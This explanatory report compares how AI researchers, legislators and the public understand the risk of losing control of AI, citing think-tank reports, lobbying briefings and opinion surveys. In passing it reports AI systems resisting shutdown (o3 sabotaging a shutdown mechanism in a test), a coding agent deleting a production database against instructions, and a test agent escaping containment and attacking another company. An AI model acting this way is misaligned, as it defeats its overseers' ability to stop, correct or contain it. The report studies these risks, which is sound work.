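# How technologists, policymakers and the public differ over the risk of losing control of AI

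## What losing control of AI means, and which groups are compared

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does against their intentions. Policymakers, AI companies and safety researchers differ considerably in how they understand, anticipate and perceive this risk, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The claim came from a working group that IST convened in 2025, with members from leading AI companies, safety and security research organisations, universities and AI policy. They thought laboratories and researchers were busy with the specifics of the problem while policymakers lacked general awareness of it. IST's description of the group has no category for legislators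 or serving officials, so the claim began as other groups' account of policymakers.

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about losing control of intelligent machines in the early days of computing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that might or might not be docile enough to explain how people could control it. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all or nearly all fields. Much of the current discussion is about less capable systems, namely frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and especially agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision).

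### Competing definitions

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that its operators are "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" results they neither wanted nor intended. For example, a company's staff could prevent an AI agent from deleting files by withholding its access, constrain it by cutting its connection while it runs, or revert the deletions by restoring the files from a backup. Under this definition, they have lost control only when they can do none of these.

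Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, count control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The system's operator may still have control at that point. A hospital, for example, may be able to switch off a model whose behaviour its developers no longer understand.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise most of the literature for never explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it depends on which person or group has the goals and at what level the goals are set. Under this definition, losing control of an AI system differs from losing control of what people care about, such as a dependable food supply. A country might be unable to steer the trading agents in its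 grain market and still have plenty of food, or it might run short even though every agent runs as designed. They accept that, as a consequence, AI far short of superintelligence can take away some of people's control, and that this possibility is not new.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal such events, quotes an AI policy practitioner who said the term was "poorly defined to date" and covered a very wide range of things. Legislators have added their own definitions, some broader than IST's.

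### Active and passive forms

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, draws the most widely used distinction, between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may find the system's decisions too fast or complex to check, or they may trust them without checking. Competition also discourages oversight, since a company that checks everything can fall behind one that does not.

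A laboratory test shows behaviour of the active kind. Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI models misbehave, gave models a task inside a sealed test environment and then tried to shut the environment down midway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models sabotaged it less often when told more clearly that shutdown took priority, though some still did. The runs show this behaviour on a small scale, and nobody lost control of anything during them.

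The passive form could occur in a welfare office that lets an AI system decide claims. An official reads every decision at first, later a sample, and eventually none, even though the system has not changed. There is evidence of habits that would lead to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who worked with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The report also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI support.

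The 2026 edition keeps the distinction but moves it into a footnote, and its section on loss of control covers only the active form. The definition has also changed. In 2025, loss of control meant that AI systems operated outside anyone's control with "no clear path" to regaining it. In 2026, it means that regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The new wording clearly includes disasters where people regain control at great expense, which the old wording left in doubt, but it excludes the welfare office. If one person answers a survey question with the report's definition in mind and another answers it with the welfare office in mind, their answers can't be compared.

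IST draws a related contrast between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* AI. People lose control *of* AI when, for example, an agent bypasses its security measures and copies itself to outside servers. They lose control *to* AI when they gradually hand over their own power to decide, by choice or because they see no way to resist. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate both with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech to a party and then lived under a system that no one in it, including its leaders, fully controlled. The two contrasts overlap but don't match exactly. For example, people can lose control to an AI system that obeys every command, if nobody is left who gives commands that matter.

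### Degrees of severity

Events also differ in size. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*; Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, and only 12 concrete enough for an estimate of the damage in money. They sorted outcomes by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. This gave them three degrees:

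- **Deviation** is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, with damage below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from an American government assessment of national threats. Their example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to pull it offline.
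- **Strict loss of control** is damage of the greatest severity that nobody can ever undo, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none was small enough to be a deviation, Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control. But people who write scenarios about AI have little reason to write one about a deleted database, which weakens that inference. Stix and colleagues also used the same money estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot separate a short catastrophe from a mild harm that never ends. And they set aside the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain to assess, which excludes much of the passive form of loss of control.

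Distinguishing between degrees of loss of control is still useful. Apollo Research argues that governments that confuse them may overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

### Misuse, malfunction and extinction

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI. A criminal who has a model write malicious software gets what he asked for, so a person is still in control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats cyber misuse and loss of control as separate areas for research. The two can overlap, because someone could instruct a capable system to resist all interference and ignore every later order, including his own. This misuse would leave nobody in control, and Bengio and colleagues class it as intentional loss of control.

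Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control. Chatbots have cited court rulings that do not exist and promised bereaved airline passengers discounts that no airline offered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses such errors and loss of control in the same chapter but under different headings, because its loss-of-control scenarios require a system with the capabilities to undermine oversight, a tendency to use them, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of these capabilities, but at levels too low to produce such a scenario. By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing AI behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

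Stix and colleagues, however, think that a malfunction could also cause a bounded or strict loss of control if the system had wide enough access, even if its goals did not conflict with people's. If they are right, the category a failure belongs to depends on whether people can stop it and recover, not on its cause.

Extinction is one of many possible results of losing control of AI. Existential risk, which covers human extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment, is also narrower than loss of control. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions futures in which humanity survives but remains marginalized indefinitely. A person can therefore consistently consider loss of control quite likely and extinction very unlikely, so a survey question about extinction is a poor substitute for one about control.

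### The three groups

*Technologists* are people who research or build AI, in companies, universities and safety organisations. Within this group, IST names industry and safety researchers as separate parties. The more than 100 contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, along with academics and members of campaigning organisations. Others work at the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. A researcher who tests models at a government institute could reasonably be counted as either a technologist or a policymaker. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

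*Policymakers* are legislators and their staff, ministers, and civil, military or security officials. Surveys seldom reach only people who hold such posts. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, whom the Institute for Security and Technology describes as current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts. Its findings are informative about the American security community, but they are weaker evidence about serving officials and have little bearing on members of a parliament who rarely vote on AI.

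*The public* is everyone who lives with AI but doesn't build or govern it for a living. Its members differ in how much they use the technology. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If people who like AI correct it less, as the experiment with AI suggestions found, then public attitudes are also among the causes of passive loss of control.

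### Five kinds of gap

A "gap" between groups can refer to at least five measurable differences: whether they are aware of the risk, how they define it, how likely they think it is, how much of it they find acceptable, and which response they prefer. Groups can differ on some of these and agree on others, as a hypothetical case illustrates. A port plans to let AI agents run its cranes and ship traffic, and a pollster questions the engineers who design the system and the councillors who must approve it.

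| What the pollster measures | Question | Engineers | Councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Had you heard of this risk before today? | 95% yes | 40% yes |
| Definition | What would count as losing control? | A lockout that staff cannot end within a day | The same |
| Probability | How likely is it in the next ten years? | 2% | 2% |
| Acceptable risk | What is the highest chance you would accept for the extra trade? | 0.1% | 5% |
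| Preferred response | What should the port do? | Keep people at the controls | Go ahead |

Both groups have the same event in mind and think it equally likely. They take opposite sides because the councillors would accept a risk fifty times as high as the engineers would. A briefing on lockouts could close the gap in awareness completely without changing the vote. If the councillors instead counted every misplaced container as a loss of control, their 2% would refer to a far more common kind of event. The two groups would then disagree about how reliable the cranes are, even though their figures matched.

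Risk tolerance is the highest probability of a harm that a person thinks society should accept for a given benefit. Surveys need to ask about it separately from how likely people think the harm is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most security experts in the IST survey judged the danger of a catastrophe caused by AI to be at or above the level they would tolerate in order to keep pursuing world leadership in AI. This answer combines a respondent's estimate of the danger with her tolerance for it. She could give it because she thinks catastrophe is likely, or because she thinks it is improbable but would tolerate even less.

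Probability also differs from the strength of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of AI models available up to mid-2025 and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". They meant that the studies pointed towards the risk but had serious limits, above all because artificial tests may not predict how models behave in real use.

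There are four main views of how the groups differ. IST's working group holds that policymakers lack knowledge that technologists have. A second view is that the public fears losing control of AI more than experts do. A third, by contrast, is that researchers and the public mostly share the same ordinary worries about AI. The fourth is that officials see the risk but cannot act on it. This view draws on the IST survey, whose respondents named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest impediments to confronting AI-driven threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

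## The view that policymakers lack what technologists know

People who hold this view think that policymakers neglect loss of control mainly because nobody has explained it to them, and that they would take the risk more seriously if they knew what technologists know. IST argues this on behalf of its working group of specialists. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, bases the same argument on several hundred meetings with legislators. ControlAI writes in *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, that "most lawmakers have never heard about superintelligent AI or its risks." Both arguments rely on the deficit model, which assumes that people disagree with experts because they lack information.

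### The working group's diagnosis

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based IST's report mainly on four closed discussions with the working group between April and October 2025. They also drew on interviews with AI researchers and machine-learning engineers, and on two tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis and decide how they would respond. Members of the group complained that policymakers were unaware of the risk, not that they had weighed it and dismissed it.

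They had an explanation for this. Criminals already use AI, so a minister can picture that danger without technical training. In February 2026, loss of control had no comparable record, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that people in AI policy often treat it as something close to science fiction. The group therefore asked whether there had been any warning shots, how to recognise them and how to communicate them. IST's answer is a set of indicators and warning levels, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) presents as a way to reach policymakers before it is too late. Events have since weakened the explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security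 threat?*

IST's two accounts of who took part differ slightly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list no government bodies, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 30 leaders in the initiative's working groups, some of them from government agencies. Some officials may therefore have helped shape the diagnosis, but neither account mentions legislators.

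The IST report also contains evidence against a general lack of awareness. In September 2025, two American senators introduced a bill that names loss of control as something the government may need to evaluate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take this as a sign that policymakers "now view it as a genuine national security concern". Both statements can be true if a few legislators know the subject well and most do not. In that case, the gap is among policymakers themselves, and the claim that they lack awareness is true of only part of the group.

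### What happened in the exercises

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew that the working group's opinion was an assumption, and they present the two exercises as a test of it. They judged that the exercises revealed "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of losing control.

The first took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technology at Johns Hopkins University. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) describes it in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). After hearing about IST's research on AI risks, participants played American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, or foreign powers such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. As the teams tried to verify it, the organisers added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses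 in infrastructure and a report that China might have discovered artificial general intelligence. The teams had to decide how to contain the problem, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all.

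This is good evidence that governments are unprepared, but it is weak evidence about what policymakers know. Experts on loss of control would also have lacked a manual. The symposium's participants came from industry, academia and think tanks as well as government, so some of the people who hesitated when playing an intelligence officer may have been technologists. IST's account of the day also includes no measure of what participants knew before or after the exercise.

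In July 2025, leaders from AI laboratories sat opposite former senior officials in an exercise in the Rocky Mountains, which Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, describes in the annual report. As the organisers pushed AI tools further into the decisions, the industry side kept looking to the officials to use the tools and act decisively. The officials answered that industry had the expertise, and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy. On his account, the officials did lack technical knowledge, as the working group had said, but the technologists also wrongly expected government to move quickly with tools its people did not trust. A long-serving leader at one of the laboratories told Reiner that the event had strongly influenced the direction of the laboratory's research.

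### What legislators told ControlAI

ControlAI has much more contact with serving legislators than IST's working group had. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with British parliamentarians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that she held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, including 140 introductory briefings. She spoke to parliamentarians in person at 126 of those briefings and only to their staff at the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

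García Martínez had already published her main findings after the first 70 or so briefings, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She reports that around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot now and then, perhaps for help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones, a view that makes it hard to worry about losing control of AI.

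Parliamentarians were also very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. Presumably they had assumed that an engineer must have written instructions for such behaviour. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and do not write its behaviour line by line, so it can acquire habits that nobody chose. A legislator who thinks an engineer wrote the bad behaviour will expect the engineer to delete it, and will see no need for a law.

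Similar reports come from the United States. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model reaches its answers. A district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on models capable of cyberattacks. This was one of the first briefings of its kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). By then, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release because of those abilities.

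However, some of the resistance García Martínez met came from disagreements about companies and governments, which a better account of how AI models work would not have settled. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for". Others suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. A third group thought that governments which had failed to clean up social media had no hope of managing AI. García Martínez replies to the suspicion about investment by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

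### Why the subject gets crowded out

García Martínez attributes the gap mainly to limited capacity rather than indifference. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four. Peers often have fewer, and some have none. Hardly anyone on these teams can spend long on AI, and most of the staff she spoke to said they would like to learn more but did not have the time.

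A member of Parliament might have four staff: two who answer letters about housing and benefits, one who runs the diary, and one who follows every bill. A 60-page paper on deceptive behaviour in language models would go to the last of them, in the same week as votes on farming and prisons. Even if the paper is free and well written, it will go unread. This is why ControlAI prefers a 45-minute conversation to a publication.

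The shortage of time is the most convincing part of the case, partly because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. It also explains why knowledge varies so much among policymakers, since ministers have departments to brief them and backbenchers do not. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez, a campaigner, quotes the speech when she briefs backbenchers.

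Small staffs also make legislators dependent on whoever comes to see them. Several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. The imbalance is larger in government. Using official disclosures for late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. British ministers therefore had plenty of contact with technologists. If they lacked knowledge of loss of control, it was because the technologists they met discussed other things, or because the ministers heard the warning and were not persuaded.

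### Whether the campaign's numbers hold up

ControlAI asks the politicians it meets to support a short statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The first members and staff to see the text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

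The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50. At that point, members began to introduce their colleagues, and constituents' emails made the subject more prominent. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. In a post on the organisation's results, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that the campaign has started to close an "awareness gap" (Andrea, 2026). He writes that ControlAI often meets legislators who have never heard of the risks and who leave as supporters.

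The fullest outside assessment is by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, though it is not very independent of ControlAI. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied most of the campaign data. The assessment discloses all of this and gives enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It had held over 160 meetings and employed about three people on this work. The assessment puts recruitment at about 94 parliamentarians a year, similar to the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union that signed up 87 members of the Commons in about 12 months. That rate assumes ControlAI started in December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing members and asking for their support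 in September 2024, which would lower the rate to 75 a year. The People's Pledge figure also covers only the Commons. ControlAI's Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the two houses, so it had recruited roughly 46 members of the Commons, or about 7% of them, which is still impressive for three people with no contacts in Parliament.

The share of briefings that produce a signature bears more directly on the view that knowledge is what policymakers lack. It was one in three in May 2025 and about one in two (48.5%) a year later, though the later figure counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. Even if all 160 or so meetings had been first meetings, each with one undecided politician, a 48.5% rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 supporters must have signed without a briefing or before one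 started. The assessment attributes only five to ten of these to constituents' emails. The rest may have followed colleagues or already known the subject. One supporter, Viscount Camrose, is a former minister for AI.

The briefings may still have been effective, but there was no comparison group, and AI risks were in the news throughout the period. lgonza and the co-author accept that some members might have reached the same position on their own. They still think ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because they found no comparable group of legislators in any other country they checked.

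### Support without understanding

A signature is also weak evidence that the signer understands loss of control. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says a member can join the list by sending "a quick email". The first sentence of the statement only reports what other people have said, and the words "loss of control" do not occur in it. Someone could sign because he wants technology companies regulated or distrusts American firms, without knowing how an AI system might escape its operators.

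Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the parliamentary campaign, combines such motives. She told Ahmed that the companies were racing towards something they themselves described as a possible threat to humanity's existence, but she also complained that Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models and was falling behind. For her, success would include both formal recognition of the threat and heavy investment in British AI. She plainly understands the argument about extinction, but a colleague who cared only about British industry could support the same campaign.

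García Martínez anticipates part of this criticism. She warns that parliamentarians are too polite ever to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she disregards compliments and looks for actions that could have consequences for the member. She counts a public signature as one, because constituents and journalists may ask the member to explain it, and "it was a compelling pitch from nice people" would not be an adequate answer. Some supporters have done more than sign. The assessment attributes 20 public statements on extinction risk to the briefings, and supporters took part in two debates in the Lords and proposed an amendment to a government bill. In September 2026, more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says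 no*. Those members had to endorse a particular law, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than signatures on the campaign statement. However, 20 statements from 125 supporters means that, by May, at most one in six had spoken publicly as a result of a briefing.

García Martínez's sample was also self-selected. She first approached parliamentarians who had an interest in AI, wrote to the rest only later, and met only those who agreed to come. If people curious enough to accept knew so little, those who ignored the invitation may know even less, which would strengthen her case. But members who already knew the subject had less reason to accept an introductory briefing, and their absence would make Parliament look more ignorant than it is. Only a test of a random sample of legislators could show which effect is larger. The figure of 80–85% is her own estimate from conversations,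 and it describes familiarity with AI in general.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what he or she could do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez accepted the point and now brings up practical steps much earlier. The remark counts against the view that awareness is the main thing missing.

### Knowledge that a briefing cannot supply

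Besides knowledge that anyone can look up, such as how developers train models, governments lack knowledge that only a developer has. The best evidence of this is in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports three exercises that the research organisation RAND developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

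The officials faced a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that their government had funded and that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. They had no reliable way to assess the model's danger themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary account, which might have been biased. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run, and the government lost the influence it had had over the first developer.

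These exercises are better evidence about officials than the one in Washington, because all the participants were officials. But they concern misuse, in which criminals directed FlowGPT and the model followed their instructions. The dependence on the developer would probably be worse in a loss of control, when the first signs might appear only in a company's internal records. Security practitioners surveyed by IST saw the same weakness in the United States, where the government cannot verify the leading laboratories' claims, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

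All these findings rest on only about ten sessions, with different scenarios and different kinds of participant. The sessions were IST's exercises, the three in Europe, and four American runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which participants acted as the president's most senior security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). None of them compared what officials knew with what technologists knew.

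Technologists might not do well in such a comparison. Apollo Research says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what loss of control "concretely denotes", and researchers have not agreed on one either. García Martínez tells parliamentarians that even the foremost experts do not know how to prevent AI systems from deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Ahmed writes that in the Hugging Face incident, the agent was reportedly outside its test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. During that week, the company could not have told policymakers about the problem.

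The European officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent technical staff who could evaluate models, and regular information from developers. They did not ask for more education about AI. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get the information from developers.

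## The view that the public fears more than experts do

The second view is that the public fears losing control of AI more than the people who research and build it do. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, calls the gap between how experts and the public picture AI's future "cavernous". In September 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, about her surveys. The published summary of the interview describes a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders, and attributes the public's anxiety partly to a belief that AI is "fundamentally uncontrollable".

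If this view is right, politicians hear less worry from technologists than they would from voters. British ministers, who met the AI industry far more often than they met campaigners such as ControlAI, would mostly have heard from the less worried side.

### American opinion in September 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly (76% against 54%), but the two groups gave similar answers on human control.

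The eight-in-ten figure measures what people want the government to do, not what they fear. Someone confident that engineers can control AI would still want them to do so, and the question included no cost. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers.

In a September 2026 poll, CBS News came closer to asking about active loss of control. According to its article on the poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want companies to slow development but not stop it.

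A third poll from that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% who were concerned about survival are therefore not all worried about loss of control. But respondents had to choose one danger, so many of those who chose misuse may be worried about agents too.

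One question in the Quinnipiac University Poll did mention a tradeoff, and 86% of respondents would make AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Individual interviews are harder to classify than poll percentages. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said he did not know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added. He was talking about his own lack of influence, not about engineers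 losing control of a machine, but a pollster who asked him about "control" might record either concern.

### Other countries

Polls from other countries are older. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports on a survey in which Britons favoured banning AI smarter than humans. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports on a German survey in which 1,100 members of the public rated possible effects of AI. On average, they rated these effects as risky, slightly useless and more bad than good.

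Public worry about AI varies by country. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Kelley and others of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in the developed countries mostly expressed worry, while people in the developing ones were excited about what AI could do. That survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since. Still, the evidence for the second view comes almost entirely from a few rich countries, and "the public" below means the American or German public.

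### Pew's paired surveys

To show that the public fears more than experts do, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions. The largest attempt is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The survey is dated, because it took place before most people had used an AI agent and well before the Hugging Face incident. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI.

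The table combines the Pew Research Center's main findings with more detailed ones from its *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. "Highly worried" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
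| Highly worried about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly worried about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly worried about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts and the public have very different general attitudes to AI, but the gap between them varies by specific worry. Experts are far less worried than the public about jobs, equally worried about bias, and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. The third view, that the two groups mostly share ordinary worries, is based on this overlap and also draws on a University College London survey of researchers.

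None of the specific worries that Pew compares is about AI escaping human control. The last row of the table concerns control in Theusch's sense, a person's say over how AI affects their own life, and the groups agree on that. Pew's surveys show that the public is gloomier about AI in general, and it is only an inference from this that the public is also gloomier about loss of control.

Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, and it warns that they represent only the experts who replied. The conferences covered business, social science and ethics as well as research and development, so many of these experts have probably never trained a frontier model. Men are also over-represented compared with the general population. Among the experts, 53% of men, 30% of women and 47% overall were more excited than concerned, so roughly seven in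 ten were men. This imbalance explains only a little of the gap between experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women, about 42% would have been more excited than concerned, still nearly four times the public's 11%.

Despite the large gap in worry, the public and experts were also close on how the government should respond. In both groups, more people worried that it would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. Pew Research Center found that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

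### A study of 71 scenarios

Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked about something close to loss of control. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, some plausible and some speculative. For example, AI might create many jobs or act according to moral concepts. A few statements described AI that humans can no longer control, that considers humans a threat or that destroys humanity.

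Each participant rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random. The main questions were how likely the development was within ten years, how risky it would be for the participant personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

| Average rating over all the scenarios | Experts | Public |
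|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

In these averages, as in Pew's, experts see less risk and more benefit than the public does. However, the experts' average verdict was also slightly negative. Experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did, so the public's greater fear does not come from expecting AI to do more.

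The differences are statistically reliable but small. Whether a participant was an expert or a member of the public accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together. The two groups also broadly agreed on which scenarios were good and which were bad. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between the experts' average value rating and the public's was 0.855, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

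Brauner and colleagues found that the public rated the darkest scenarios, such as AI destroying humanity or perceiving humans as a threat, more negatively than experts did. This is the most direct evidence that the public fears more than experts do, but it is weak. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public. The ratings were also meant to measure how good or bad each outcome would be if it happened, which should leave little room for disagreement about the end of humanity. Experts who rated it less negatively may have done so because they doubted it would happen.

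The expert group was a convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 AI researchers, including their own academic contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Most of those who took part worked in Germany. Basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field were enough to count as an expert, and only 57 of the 119 participants described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority. The results therefore better reflect the views of academics who work with AI than those of the people who decide what a frontier model may do.

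### Whether experts discount risk

Brauner and colleagues also examined how people weigh risk and benefit when forming an overall judgment. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they wrote that the public gives risk half as much weight as benefit, while experts give it only a third as much.

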